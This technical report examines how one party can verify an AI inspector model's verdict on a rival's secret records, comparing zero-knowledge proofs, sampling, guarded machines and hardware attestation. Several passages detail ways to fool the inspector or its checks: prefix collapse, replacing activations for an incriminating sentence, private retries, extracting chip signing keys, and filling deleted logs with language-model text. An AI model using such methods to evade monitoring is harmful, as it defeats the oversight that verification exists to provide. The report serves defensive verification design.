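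So far, however, proving with sampling still takes far longer than running the model. With all 315 samples, an exchange of 152 tokens took 3,878 seconds to prove on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as running the model. A later version took 570 seconds on a larger card, about 103 times as long as running the model, and produced an 8 MB proof that takes 11 seconds to check. It used 153 samples, which are enough for a weaker guarantee when somebody other than the prover supplies the random seed. FlashProve's full proofs had a measured overhead of about 72 times on a model with 400 billion parameters, although the baselines differ. Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses to keep the cost of proving below the cost of serving.

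The rounding limits can also prevent an honest A from proving its verdict if it overlooks a default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 recorded rows in two types of matrix product exceeded the limits, by up to 31 times. With the right settings, Song found no false rejections in 1.8 million blocks.

A dishonest party might also exploit the permitted errors. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that, for any network, someone can build another with the same outputs in which they can produce almost any result by choosing tiny errors at each layer. A and B can reduce this risk by choosing the weights together. An integer inspector removes the risk if the proof system accepts only one correct output for each step.

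### When one token decides the verdict

FlashProve-Next tolerates misbehaviour below its threshold. Song writes that at the default of 0.5, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the output tokens, without violating the claim the proof supports. Random samples would usually expose cheating on that scale, but they are much less likely to expose small changes. With 105 samples, a run with 10% of it wrong passes about once in 64,000 attempts, and a run with 1% wrong passes about once in three. A can make these attempts in private.

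The pool for output tokens partly protects a one-token verdict. Because the pool contains only that token, every sample from it checks the verdict, and A cannot write "no" when the model's scores clearly favour "yes". A can still change the scores by tampering with the earlier computation.

Song describes one way to do this, which he calls prefix collapse. The cheater sets the internal values for the whole prompt to zero at one layer. The later layers are then consistent with those zeros, so in a model with 80 layers, only about 4% of the computation might count as wrong. At that rate, a cheater would get past 105 samples about once in 73 attempts. Song excludes this attack from his guarantee as too exotic for a commercial provider, and nobody has measured what it does to the answers. A would have good reason to try it, because it could stop the inspector from using the records.

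A smaller change might be enough. Suppose one incriminating sentence takes up 20 tokens in a window of 1,000, and the inspector has 48 layers. A replaces the internal values for those tokens at one layer with values from an innocent sentence and computes everything else honestly. This affects 20 of the 48,000 token-layer combinations, or 0.04%. Song's rule about neighbouring steps might double the share to 0.08%, but 105 samples would still miss the change 92% of the time. Catching it with Song's usual certainty would take about 87,000 samples per pool, more than the 48,000 combinations in the window.

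B could stop A's private retries by sending a random number after A has committed to the run. A would then have only one attempt, but in this example that attempt would still very likely succeed. Sampling within the run is therefore unacceptable as B's only check when the verdict depends on one token.

### Sealing the layers first

*Seal, Then Sample* proves random parts of an integer model. It cuts the network into chunks of roughly half a layer, commits to the values at every boundary, and only then selects the chunks to prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

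The largest test used Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and a context of only eight tokens. The prover sealed 163 chunks and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds, after an integer run that took 13.5 hours on ordinary processors. The proof was 4.3 MB and took 46 seconds to check. Two of the five chunks were compulsory, so the random sample covered three of the other 161 and would catch a single false chunk among them with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. Reaching a 95% chance of catching the same error would take 160 independent audits.

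This probability rises only in proportion to the number of samples. To catch one false chunk 95% of the time, B would need proofs of 153 of the 161 chunks, which is almost a full proof. The encoding used to commit to the weights spreads any change over most positions, but a record of a neural network's run has no such redundancy, so a single false chunk does not show up anywhere else.

In a smaller test on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. The prover can also pack several requests into one proof, but they then share one random sample. Packing twelve requests took 182 seconds, and separate proofs would have taken about 6.5 times as long.

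Private retries are even easier here. On GPT-2, a cheater could replace a false boundary value and draw a new sample every 12.5 milliseconds. With ten chunks sampled at random from 25, two of them false, the cheater needed three attempts on average to draw a sample that missed both. To prevent this, B would have to record A's commitment before sending a random number, and accept only one commitment per verdict.

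The prototype also lacks zero knowledge, so a proof could reveal something about A's records. It relies on a penalty to deter cheating. If every run is audited with a 1.9% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than about 54 times the gain from cheating. A and B would struggle to agree on such a penalty for concealing a forbidden training run.

### Proving only some of the verdicts

A could instead prove some windows completely and leave the rest unproved. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to commercial services. An auditor poses as a customer, sends ordinary questions, and afterwards demands proofs for the answers. The provider must not be able to recognise the auditor, and the guarantee covers only providers that cheat on at least 10% of requests.

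Suppose a provider falsifies 10% of its answers and a test exposes only 1% of the false answers it examines. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance. If the test exposed every false answer, 29 requests would be enough. These numbers do not depend on how many customers the provider has, which is why Guo and colleagues report an overhead of about 1% or less. Their proofs measure how far the served model's scores are from those of a full-precision version. These distances can expose a substitute model over many requests, but they would not settle a close verdict on one window.

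A and B can use full integer proofs without a disguised auditor. A first commits to all its records and states that the inspector returns "no violation" for every window. B then picks windows at random, so A cannot predict them, and A must prove the verdict for each. The agreement should treat a missing proof as a failed check. Otherwise, A could blame a computer fault whenever B picked a window for which A's stated verdict was false.

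This check is more likely to catch a violation when more windows would reveal it. A million tokens make 977 windows of the length FlashProve uses. If B picks 100 of them, it has a 10% chance of catching a violation that only one window reveals, and an 89% chance if 20 windows reveal it. For a million tokens, the saving is hardly worth the risk of missing a violation.

For a billion tokens, a 1% sample would cut the proving time to about 25 GPU-hours. A large training run probably leaves traces in many job logs and messages. If 500 windows contained traces that the inspector recognised, the sample would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of those windows. The sample would probably miss a plan that appeared in only one document. B could ask for full proofs of the most important files, such as project plans, and sample the rest.

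### Following random paths through the network

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues published a much faster protocol that uses no zero-knowledge proof. The prover first commits to its intermediate values. The verifier then picks an output value at random, and the prover opens it along with the values and weights that produced it. The verifier repeats that calculation, picks one of the values that went into it at random, and continues backwards in the same way until it reaches the original input.

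On Llama-2-7B, committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same computer. The proof is about 3.4 MB, and checking it took 12 milliseconds.

This speed depends on a statistical assumption that Anchuri and colleagues call *trace separation*. The assumption is that two models with clearly different outputs also differ in many of their intermediate values, so a random path will show the difference. They tested this on two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They checked 50 random paths for each of 3,522 dog pictures, and the two classifiers differed measurably on every path. The chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B also differed measurably at every layer on 25 text sequences.

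Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge the intermediate values of Llama-2-7B. They checked about 3.5 million paths through their forgeries, and none came close to passing. These results are encouraging for a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model, but they cover only particular attacks. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

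Anchuri and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to classifiers with two possible outputs, because a cheater can only flip the answer. This argument seems too weak for A's case, because A could run the agreed inspector, put one false value into a hidden layer, and compute everything after it honestly. Anchuri and colleagues note elsewhere that a single path through a layer with *N* values finds one false value with a probability of at most 1/*N*. In a layer of 4,096 values, B would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding it, and the proofs could total as much as 42 GB.

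The protocol is unsuitable in any case because it doesn't keep A's records secret. The prover opens unencrypted values along paths that each end at the input. Since B knows the inspector's weights, it could use those values to recognise words from A's records. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero knowledge later, which would make the protocol slower.

### Running the model again

The most direct check is to run the inspector a second time and compare the results. This takes about as much computation as the first run and misses almost nothing, provided the second machine can be trusted and has the same weights and records.

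Floating-point models complicate the comparison because honest machines can produce slightly different numbers. TOPLOC, a system that Song describes, solves this with a fingerprint of the model's activations. As the model runs, the provider stores the largest values from the model's last layer in compressed form, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 MB for a million tokens. The checker runs the model once over the finished text and tests whether its own values are close enough. Another system, DiFR, compares the chosen tokens or a compressed version of the activations, and detects 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly.

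With either method, the checker needs the full text, because checking a fingerprint requires computing the expected values from the same input. B is not allowed to see that input, so a fingerprint helps only if a third party or a machine can read the records on B's behalf.

A *jointly guarded machine* could check the verdict. Both sides would examine the computer and its software, lock it in a room that both guard, and allow only the final result to leave. A would load the records, and the machine would check them against A's commitment before running the inspector. If the machine can process all the records, it can produce the verdict, and A's earlier run is unnecessary. If it is too slow, it can rerun a random selection of windows, which has the same limits as proving a random selection. An inspector that uses integer arithmetic needs no fingerprint, because a correct rerun gives exactly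 the same answer.

This arrangement is simple, but both sides must trust the machine. A must be sure it has no hidden transmitter, and B must be sure A has not altered it. The two sides could use two machines from different suppliers and require the same answer from both. In *refereed delegation*, a related method, a referee narrows a disagreement between two machines down to one step and recomputes only that step. This method works only if at least one of the machines follows the protocol.

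### Delegating the heavy work

A small guarded machine would be easier to examine, but it cannot run a large inspector alone. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak computer, the client, can use a powerful server that it does not trust. The server does the matrix multiplications, and the client does the remaining steps. The weights can be public.

The client checks the server's products with random combinations of the matrix's rows. Suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the client wants to multiply it by (5, 6). The server returns (17, 39). The client picks a random multiplier, here ten, and adds ten times the second row to the first, which gives (31, 42). Multiplying this by (5, 6) gives 407. Combining the server's two numbers in the same way must also give 407, and 17 + 10 × 39 does. If the server had returned 40 instead of 39, the result would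 have been 417 and the check would have failed.

Combining all the rows of a large matrix takes as much work as the multiplication itself. Using only a few rows is faster but usually misses an error in one entry. Merbaum and colleagues therefore encode each matrix in advance so that a single error spreads over many positions. Checking a few random positions is then enough to find it.

A desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card used a server to generate 24 to 33 verified tokens a second from the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, which the desktop could not have run alone. The server does almost no extra work.

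Maverick has a privacy mode that hides the client's prompt and the response from the server. The client adds a random mask to each input and removes its effect from the answer. In the verification-only mode, the server sees the prompt. Neither mode hides anything from the client, and only the client gets the assurance. If A were the client and B the server, privacy mode would hide A's records from B, but B would have no evidence for the verdict A reported.

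Maverick becomes useful if the jointly guarded machine is the client and A's own GPUs are the server. A's GPUs may see A's records, so the faster verification-only mode is enough. B then has to trust only the small guarded machine. Maverick's speed at reading long records is less certain, because the published rates for Llama 4 are for writing text. On Qwen3-32B, Maverick made the desktop at least 81 times as fast at writing text, but only 7 to 11 times as fast at producing the first token. An inspection is almost entirely reading, so A and B would have to measure reading speed before relying on Maverick.

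### Trusting the chip maker

Hardware attestation replaces the guards with a chip that signs a statement about what it runs. B's confidence in this statement rests on a chain of trust:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.

2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes its internal software and the program it loads. That program hashes the inspector's weights and A's records.

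3. The chip signs these hashes together with the verdict and a fresh random number from B.

4. B uses the maker's public key to check the certificate and the signature, and compares the hashes with the agreed ones.

The records stay on A's premises, and B sees only hashes and the verdict. Song cites a slowdown of 2.9% on an NVIDIA H100 with 64 requests running at once and 15.4% with a single request. Guo and colleagues give about 20%. Even a 20% slowdown is tiny compared with the overhead of generating a proof.

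NVIDIA already sells GPUs with this feature, and cloud companies rent them to customers who want to protect data from the cloud operator. Song points out that the method does not extend to some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

Both sides have to trust the maker's secret keys, its internal software and its protection against *side channels*, such as power use or timing, that can reveal secrets. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such products. Some attacks need only software, while others need physical access to the chip or its memory. If the maker is based in A's country, B may also worry that the government there could force the maker to sign false certificates.

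Physical control matters more in an inspection than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud company has little reason to take apart its own machines to deceive a customer, and would lose its business if anyone found out. A may have a strong motive to cheat, expert engineers, and months alone with the chip. If A extracts the chip's signing key, it can sign any verdict it likes without running the inspector, and B cannot tell the forgeries from genuine verdicts until somebody discovers the theft. Attestation is therefore much more useful in a jointly guarded room, where A cannot work on the chip unobserved. On A's own premises, B should combine it with full proofs of randomly chosen windows.

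### Which check A and B should choose

Full proofs are practical for about a million tokens, so A and B have little reason to accept a weaker check at that size. For a billion tokens, they could combine full proofs of the important files with a random sample of the rest, or agree on a guarded machine. The table covers the case where both sides know the inspector's weights. None of the checks shows that the records are genuine.

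| Check | What B must trust | Who sees the records besides A | Added cost | What it can miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof of every window | The proof system | Nobody | About 72 times the GPU time of an ordinary run | Almost nothing within the claim | The records are small enough |
| Full proofs of random windows | The proof system and a fair draw | Nobody | In proportion to the sample | A violation visible in only a few windows | The archive is huge and a violation would leave many traces |
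| Random blocks of each run (FlashProve-Next) | The proof system and the rounding limits | Nobody | About 100 times an ordinary run, on a small model | Small changes aimed at one verdict | The main worry is a cheaper substitute model |
| Sealed layers, a few of them proved | The proof system, its setup and a fair draw | B may learn internal values | About a fifth of a full proof in one test | One false chunk, 98% of the time in the largest test | The records are not secret and penalties are high |
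| Random paths through the network | Statistical assumptions | B sees internal values and some words | Milliseconds | A single false value | The records are not secret and the worry is a swapped model |
| Second run on a guarded machine | The machine and its guards | The machine | About one ordinary run | Anything a tampered machine hides | Both sides accept a shared room |
| Small guarded machine using A's GPUs (Maverick) | The machine and its guards | The machine | Little on A's GPUs, but reading may be slow | Anything a tampered machine hides | The shared machine is too small for the inspector |
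| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and that nobody has extracted the key | Only the chip | About 3–20% | Any false verdict, if A has the key | The chip is in a guarded room, or a second check backs it up |

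## Testing the proof system before relying on it

B's confidence depends on the proof software, whether A proves every window or only a sample. Soundness is a theorem about a protocol, which is a list of messages and checks. B runs a program that implements the protocol, and a bug in that program can let false proofs through even if the theorem is correct. A also depends on the software, because the proving program handles A's records.

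### Where the software can depart from the theorem

| Flaw | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The circuit divides 50 by 8, but nobody added the check that the answer is small | A can claim that the answer is 32 |
| Incorrect use of Fiat–Shamir | The program leaves one of A's messages out of the hash | A can change that message after seeing the question |
| Compromised setup | Somebody kept the secret number behind the public parameters | That person can open a commitment to a false value |
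| Integer overflow | The verifier counts its checks in 32 bits, so 4,294,967,296 becomes 0 | The verifier may skip the checks |
| Wrong claim | B's program takes the prompt or the checking key from a file that A supplies | B accepts a valid proof of something else |

Missing constraints are hard to find by ordinary testing, because honest proofs pass with or without them. Engineers could use a faulty system for years and see no errors. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) warn in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that one bug in a shared component, such as the code that checks hash trees, silently invalidates every proof that relies on it.

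A wrong claim is easier to prevent. B's program should build all the public values from B's own copy of the signed specification and take from A only the verdict, the commitment to the records and the proof.

### The 2025 result on Fiat–Shamir

Even when Fiat–Shamir is used correctly, the usual security argument assumes that the hash function replacing B's questions is perfectly random. But a real hash function is a short public program, so somebody could design a computation with that program in mind.

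At the CRYPTO 2025 conference, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this difference matters for proofs based on GKR. This protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, uses sumcheck to check a circuit layer by layer. Some proof systems for neural networks, such as zkCNN, build on it. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarises the result as showing that for every hash function, there is a circuit, built to suit that function, for which the system accepts a false statement.

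Replacing the hash function therefore does not solve the problem. However, the result applies only to specially built circuits, so it does not make every GKR proof forgeable. An ordinary inspector model is not such a circuit unless somebody has tampered with it. So A and B should each generate the circuit from the agreed architecture, using a program that both have read, and check that the two circuits are identical. Testing the inspector's answers is not enough, because a tampered circuit might answer every test question correctly.

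Some designers have responded by claiming less. The same GKR paper proves soundness only for the interactive version, in which a live verifier sends random questions, and makes no claim about the Fiat–Shamir version. Other theorems address a different danger, a prover that retries until it gets an easy question. *Folding Custom Gates with Verifier Input* (2024) relies on one such theorem, which states that a Fiat–Shamir proof is sound if the interactive protocol stays sound even when a cheating prover can go back and ask for new questions. Song's round-by-round bounds for FlashProve-Next address the same danger. These results still treat the hash as ideal, so they do not rule out an attack that uses a specially built circuit.

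A and B need only a few verdicts a year, so they could avoid the assumption by returning to the interactive version, despite its drawbacks. But B could then choose its questions to extract information from A. To prevent this, B could commit to a random number for each question, A could reply with another, and they could use the sum as the question, so that neither side could choose it.

### What formal verification covers in FlashProve

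*Formal verification* means writing a theorem and its proof in a language that a computer can check. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a popular system for this, to state and prove completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for their protocol. Constantin reports that they did this partly because Claude had helped build FlashProve and people can find Claude's choices hard to audit.

FlashProve comes with two verifiers, as Pogorelec describes. One is a slow reference program written in Lean. The developers have proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but no theorem covers the C++ program. It might accept a proof that the Lean program would reject, and A would have a reason to look for such a proof. Since B needs few verdicts, it could also run the Lean verifier, at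 least on the proofs for the most important files.

The developers warn that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not all match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the release includes an interactive viewer to help.

No one has formally verified the proving program. This need not threaten soundness, because B's verifier checks the proof, whatever program produced it. The soundness theorem already covers a prover that A has rewritten to cheat. An accidental bug in the prover will usually produce a proof that B rejects.

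No check in the verifier shows whether a proof leaks information. If the prover used predictable numbers as its random masks, B's verifier would still accept the proof, and B could remove the masks. A therefore has to audit the prover, especially if the software comes from B or another competitor. A should compile it from source code that its own engineers have read, and supply its own random numbers. It should also run the prover on a machine with no network connection and let only the finished proof leave.

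### The gaps in the SP1 verification

Succinct's SP1 proves that a conventional program ran correctly. A could use such a system for a rule that needs no judgement, such as a limit on total chip-hours. SP1's circuit has a separate set of constraints for each kind of machine instruction. Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* (2025) describes the first step towards verifying these constraints, a Lean proof for addition and subtraction. In October 2025 Succinct and Nethermind announced that they had verified all 62 instructions in SP1's core against the official specification of RISC-V, the instruction set that SP1 uses.

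*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, which Gunton (2026) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, reports that only 51 of them had complete and correct proofs.

| Type of instruction | Announced | Complete and correct | What was wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem left out valid inputs |
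| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, and one instruction had no theorem |

Because of a copying error, the contradictory theorem assumed that one value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof even though it established nothing about the instruction. Four of the unfinished proofs also had the wrong goal, because they compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte.

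Ordinary testing found another fault. SP1 passed 62 of 64 official RISC-V tests. One failure involved an instruction that SP1 had never included. The other involved a jump instruction. SP1 omitted the step that sets the last bit of the target address to zero, so the prover crashed on some valid programs. The Lean theorem did not cover this case because it assumed that such inputs would not occur. Succinct has since fixed the bug.

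Gunton describes no way to prove a false claim with SP1. The jump bug stopped honest proofs, and the instruction with the contradictory theorem had always worked correctly. Still, a crash like the one from the jump bug would leave an honest A with no proof to send.

The SP1 theorems also covered one instruction at a time and assumed that the parts connecting the instructions were correct. A similar gap in an inspector's proof could let A compute every layer correctly but feed one of them the wrong numbers. Gunton recommends a few theorems that cover the whole system. A and B should ask for a single theorem about the complete claim, from the commitments to the verdict.

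### Reading the theorems

In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how much of this work still falls to people. Dalal, who also helped to develop FlashProve, used Claude to check about 30 pages of arguments for VEIL, a method of adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. This took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas experts formalising a proof by hand often need ten times as long. Dalal also found an error through the check. The paper had described one protocol as perfectly zero-knowledge, but it had only a statistical guarantee against an honest verifier, which allows a tiny leak. Dalal notes that this makes no difference once Fiat–Shamir replaces the verifier's questions.

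Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements. Claude sometimes swapped "for every" and "there exists" and defined dishonest provers that remembered less than a real one would. A theorem about such a prover can be correct and still give B no protection against A. Checking the definitions for a full protocol can mean reading about a thousand lines of Lean.

An AI model can help with that reading. After the jump bug was found, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list the assumptions and the goal of every SP1 theorem and compare them with the specification. This uncovered both the contradictory theorem and the wrong goals. A and B could each run such an audit with their own models.

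Lean's proof checker can have bugs as well. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) cites two August 2026 reports on flaws in Lean's *kernel*, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean now includes four more kernels. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one and proved it consistent. Another is a Rust version of that kernel, and a bug in Lean's own compiler is very unlikely to affect both. A and B should recheck all their Lean proofs with every kernel, which takes one command. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends extra tests for AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it.

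### Hash-based proofs or a trusted setup

A and B also have to choose between KZG commitments, which need a trusted setup, and hash-based commitments, which do not. The setup is less of an obstacle for two rivals than for a company with millions of customers. If A and B run the setup themselves, B does not have to trust A as long as B is sure that its own share of the secret number never leaked. An outsider who relied on the proof later would have to trust that A and B had not colluded.

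Quantum computers are a stronger reason to choose hashes. A large enough quantum computer could recover the secret number behind KZG from the public parameters. Known quantum attacks only weaken hash functions, and longer hashes make up for this. Razzaq notes that the blockchain network Starknet uses hash-based proofs, as FlashProve does.

Hash-based proofs are not automatically secure against quantum attackers. *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (2014) constructs an artificial setting in which a Fiat–Shamir proof is secure against ordinary computers but not against quantum ones. This is not an attack on any system in use, but A and B should ask whether their system's security proof covers quantum attackers.

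A proof that B has already checked would stay just as reliable if a quantum computer were built later. But A could use the quantum computer to open an old KZG commitment to different records, which matters if the commitment stays in force for years. Secrecy also has to last, since B can store a proof and attack it decades later.

Hash-based proofs are much larger, but 18 GB for a million tokens is manageable. A and B should probably accept the extra size to avoid having to run and defend a setup ceremony.

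### One specification and two verifiers

Before the first inspection, engineers from both sides should together read the specification and the Lean definitions line by line. They should mark how each security claim is supported. Song uses labels in the FlashProve-Next paper to separate, for example, machine-checked proofs from assumptions, measurements and open questions. The specification should also list the exact version of every program. Gunton notes that the SP1 proofs came without a record of the SP1 version they covered.

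Each side then writes its own verifier from the specification, without sharing code and preferably in a different programming language. FlashProve-Next has separate verifiers in Rust and Python, but they come from the same project, so a misunderstanding by its developers could affect both. Rivals are less likely to make the same mistakes, though an error in the shared specification would still affect both verifiers.

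B should accept a verdict only if both A's verifier and its own accept the proof. A dishonest A would then need a false proof that passes both. If B's verifier rejects a proof that A's accepts, the two sides can compare the programs step by step until they find where the results differ. This comparison also protects A if B has written a verifier that rejects honest proofs.

Verified code needs testing too. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports on nine years of HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications they had verified the code against. More often, users found bugs in small unverified parts, usually on kinds of machine that the developers had not tested. A and B should therefore test on the machines they will use.

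### False claims and honest claims

The verifiers must reject false claims. To test this, B's engineers should start with a valid proof about invented records and change one thing at a time, such as the verdict, the prompt, a weight, the commitment to the records or B's random number.

These tests are necessary but fairly weak, because most altered proofs fail at the first hash check. B's engineers should also modify the prover to run the wrong computation and then try to construct a proof that the verifier will accept. FlashProve-Next's tests include this kind of cheating, and its newer version passed all 14 cases in Song's set. That is good evidence that it catches those forms of cheating, but A could try one that the set doesn't include. The tests also cover only soundness, and Song has not yet completed the zero-knowledge argument for that version.

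A and B can estimate how good their tests are by planting faults. One team secretly removes constraints from copies of the circuit, and another team tries to find out which copies are faulty. If the tests catch 45 of 50 planted faults, about one in ten similar faults would probably escape them.

The verifiers must also accept honest claims. A million tokens of records require 977 proofs. To keep the chance of any failure among them below 1%, the failure rate must be no more than about one proof in 100,000. To be 95% sure of this, A and B would need roughly 300,000 successful test proofs in a row, which would take one H100 about a month at FlashProve's speed. They could avoid most of that time by running only the integer model on most test records and checking that every value stays within its permitted range. The test records should include awkward inputs, such as empty files, very long lines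 and unusual characters.

### What a proof can reveal by its size, timing or absence

A needs its own tests for secrecy. It could prepare two sets of invented records that receive the same verdict, make a proof for one of them, and ask B's engineers to guess which set it used. Over 200 such pairs, the engineers would get about 100 right by guessing alone. More than 120 right answers would be a strong sign of a leak. A lower score would not prove secrecy, because someone might later find a better attack.

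The number of proofs also reveals the length of A's records. A could add blank windows so that it always sends the same number of proofs. It could also make every proof file the same length and send the proofs at a fixed hour, however long they took to make.

If the two sides put the prover in a jointly guarded room, B's guards might learn secrets by measuring its power use or running time. Programmers try to prevent such leaks by writing code that always takes the same steps. But Bhargavan warns that compilers can undo this, and that his company does not prove the finished programs free of these leaks. A should therefore keep the prover on its own premises.

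A missing proof is harder to disguise, because whether a proof fails can depend on the hidden records. Song lets a service refuse or delay proofs only under public rules that do not depend on secrets, and records outages in a public log. A and B could list acceptable reasons for a missing proof in advance, such as a power cut that B can confirm. Giving the inspector a defined result for every input would remove most other reasons.

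### When somebody finds a flaw

New flaws are likely to appear after the first inspection. De Moura writes that AI agents are very effective at finding software vulnerabilities. Either side could use such agents against the other. Neither can rely on the other to report what it finds, because A gains by hiding a flaw that lets false proofs through and B gains by hiding one that reveals A's records. The two should publish the software and jointly pay outsiders for any flaw they report.

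Either side should be able to suspend use of the software immediately by alleging a flaw, but should then have to demonstrate the flaw to a referee within a fixed time, such as two weeks. It could demonstrate a soundness flaw by getting the software to accept a false claim about invented records. Without a deadline, A could avoid every inspection by alleging a new flaw.

How a flaw affects earlier verdicts depends on its type. If the bug was in the verifier, B can run the corrected program on the proofs it has stored. If the circuit lacked a constraint, A has to make new proofs from the same committed records, so it must keep those records and the random numbers used in the commitments. A secrecy flaw is worse, because B already has the old proofs and could extract secrets from them. A could reduce this risk by requiring B to check proofs only on a jointly guarded machine that then deletes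 them, but B could not recheck them later.

During a suspension, A should keep committing to its records on schedule. The verdict would then come late, but A would gain no extra time to rewrite the records.

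## Tying the hidden input to real and complete records

Suppose the proof software has no flaws and B has checked every proof, but A has trained Heron, a model twice the permitted size. Before committing to its records, A changed the model's size in the project plan, deleted a week of job logs and had a language model write dull messages to fill the gap. The inspector correctly returns "no violation" for these records. All 977 proofs are valid, but B has learned only that A can produce innocent-looking text.

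The relation that A proves holds for invented records as well as for real ones. A and B therefore need four further guarantees.

| Requirement | What it means | How A could cheat without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Each record comes from the source it names | Write a job log that no machine produced |
| Completeness | Nothing from the agreed sources is missing | Leave out the Heron folder |
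| Freshness | The records come from the agreed period | Submit logs from before the Heron run |
| One counted run | Each record gets one verdict, and B knows of every official attempt | Rearrange the records until the inspector passes them |

### Signing records at the source

A device makes a *digital signature* by signing a file with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the device signed exactly that file. Some cameras keep a secret key in a protected chip and sign each photograph as they take it. In A's data centre, the program that schedules computing jobs could sign every log entry, and the mail server could sign every message. If A then changed Heron's size in an old entry, the signature would no longer match the text.

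However, a device signs whatever reaches it. A photographer can point a signing camera at a screen, and A can submit Heron to the scheduler as forty small jobs with harmless names. A also owns the scheduler and may be able to extract its key. *Hearsay* (2026) discusses the same problem in software that runs AI agents and logs their actions. If the software hashes its own log, the hash shows only that nobody has changed the log since. The paper compares such logs to hearsay in court, where a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what it did.

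Signatures therefore help most when A does not have sole control of the device, as with a sealed power meter that both sides have inspected. They help least with engineers' messages, because a signature can prove that an engineer's account sent the words "we cancelled Heron", but not that the engineer was telling the truth.

### Checking the signature inside the proof

B cannot check a signature on a record it may not see, so A has to include the check in its claim. Let *s* be the original file, *σ* its signature, *K* the device's public key and *R* an agreed rule for trimming the file. Two conditions join the three in the relation:

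4. Check(*K*, *s*, *σ*) = valid
5. *x* = *R*(*s*)

A keeps *s* and *σ* secret, while both sides know *K* and *R*. The fourth condition ties the original file to the device, and the fifth ties the inspector's input *x* to the original file. Because one proof covers all five conditions, A cannot use the signature from one file and give the inspector a different file.

Trimming is useful because records contain salaries and customers' names, as well as repetitive lines that would fill the inspector's short windows. *R* has to be a fixed program, such as one that deletes the salary field from every entry, because A would cut the passages about Heron if it could choose what to remove.

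The signature covers a hash of the file, so the proof has to recompute that hash over the whole original, including the parts that *R* removes. Datta, Chen and Boneh measured how much time and money this takes for news photographs in *VerITAS* (2024). Editors crop or resize a photograph after the camera has signed it, so the signature no longer matches. VerITAS proves that the published picture came from a signed original through permitted edits only. For a 90 MB image, the proof took just over 13 minutes and cost about $0.54 in rented computing. When the signer had more computing power than a camera, the proof took just over three minutes and cost $0.13. Checking the proof took less than a second in both cases.

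A's text is small by comparison. A million tokens of English take up about 5 MB, and a billion about 5 GB, the size of 56 of these images. At the slower rate, a billion tokens would take about 12 hours and cost $30. The actual cost also depends on the number of signatures, since a million separately signed messages would need a million checks. The mail server could avoid this by putting each day's messages into a hash tree and signing only the root.

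### Exposing deletions

A signature on each entry does not reveal that another entry has disappeared. A *hash chain* does, because each hash also covers the one before it:

*h*₁ = H(*h*₀, entry 1), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2), and so on.

If A removes the third of five entries, every hash from *h*₃ onwards changes. Suppose the device adds a salt to each entry, so that B cannot guess the contents, and sends B the latest hash every hour. A's proof must then show that the inspector read every entry between two hashes that B already holds.

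The chain protects only the records that are added to it. *Hearsay* describes a widely used agent program whose log contained nothing false and no sign that anything was missing. A's engineers could plan Heron on paper, or train it on machines that do not report to the chain. A could also delete an entry before the device sends its next hourly hash.

B has to look for missing records by sampling the machines, because sampling A's log can only turn up records that are in it. Suppose B's engineers may visit the data centre, pick a machine at random and write down its number and the time. A must later prove that its committed log has an entry for that machine at that time, without revealing the entry. If the log omits 5% of the running jobs, 60 spot checks have a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission.

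Totals can also reveal gaps. A site with 10,000 GPUs provides 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the logged jobs and idle time add up to only 6 million, A has to account for the other 1.2 million.

### Committing before the question

When B receives a hash, it knows that the entries behind the hash already existed. To check that they are recent, B can send the device a new random number every hour for it to add to the chain. Any entry between the number B sent at 2 p.m. and the hash it received at 3 p.m. must have entered the chain in that hour. This works well for a meter that takes its own readings, but less well for text, because A could feed last year's messages into the chain as new ones.

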